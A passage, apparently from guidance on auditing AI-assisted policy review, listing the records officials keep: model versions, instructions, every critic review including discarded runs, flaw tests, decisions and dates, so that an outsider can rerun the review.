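- the exact version of every model, its instructions, its settings, and the documents and tools it could use;
- the names of the people who chose the critics and wrote the instructions, and any interest they had in the result;
- every review in full, including runs that the officials repeated or discarded, since they could otherwise keep asking until a critic approved;
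- the results of tests with known flaws, including false alarms and flaws that several critics missed together;
- the decision on each objection, who made it, and whether it depended on a check or on judgement;
- the probabilities used in any calculation, with reasons, and the date on which the officials chose them, which should be before the reviews arrived;
- the disagreements that remained, with the root of each;
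- the final decision, the results that would reverse it, the dates for checking them and the person responsible.

The outsider should be able to give the same memo to a new panel and compare the objections. Developers withdraw old models, so an exact repeat may soon be impossible. The full text of the original reviews may then be the only evidence of what the first critics did.
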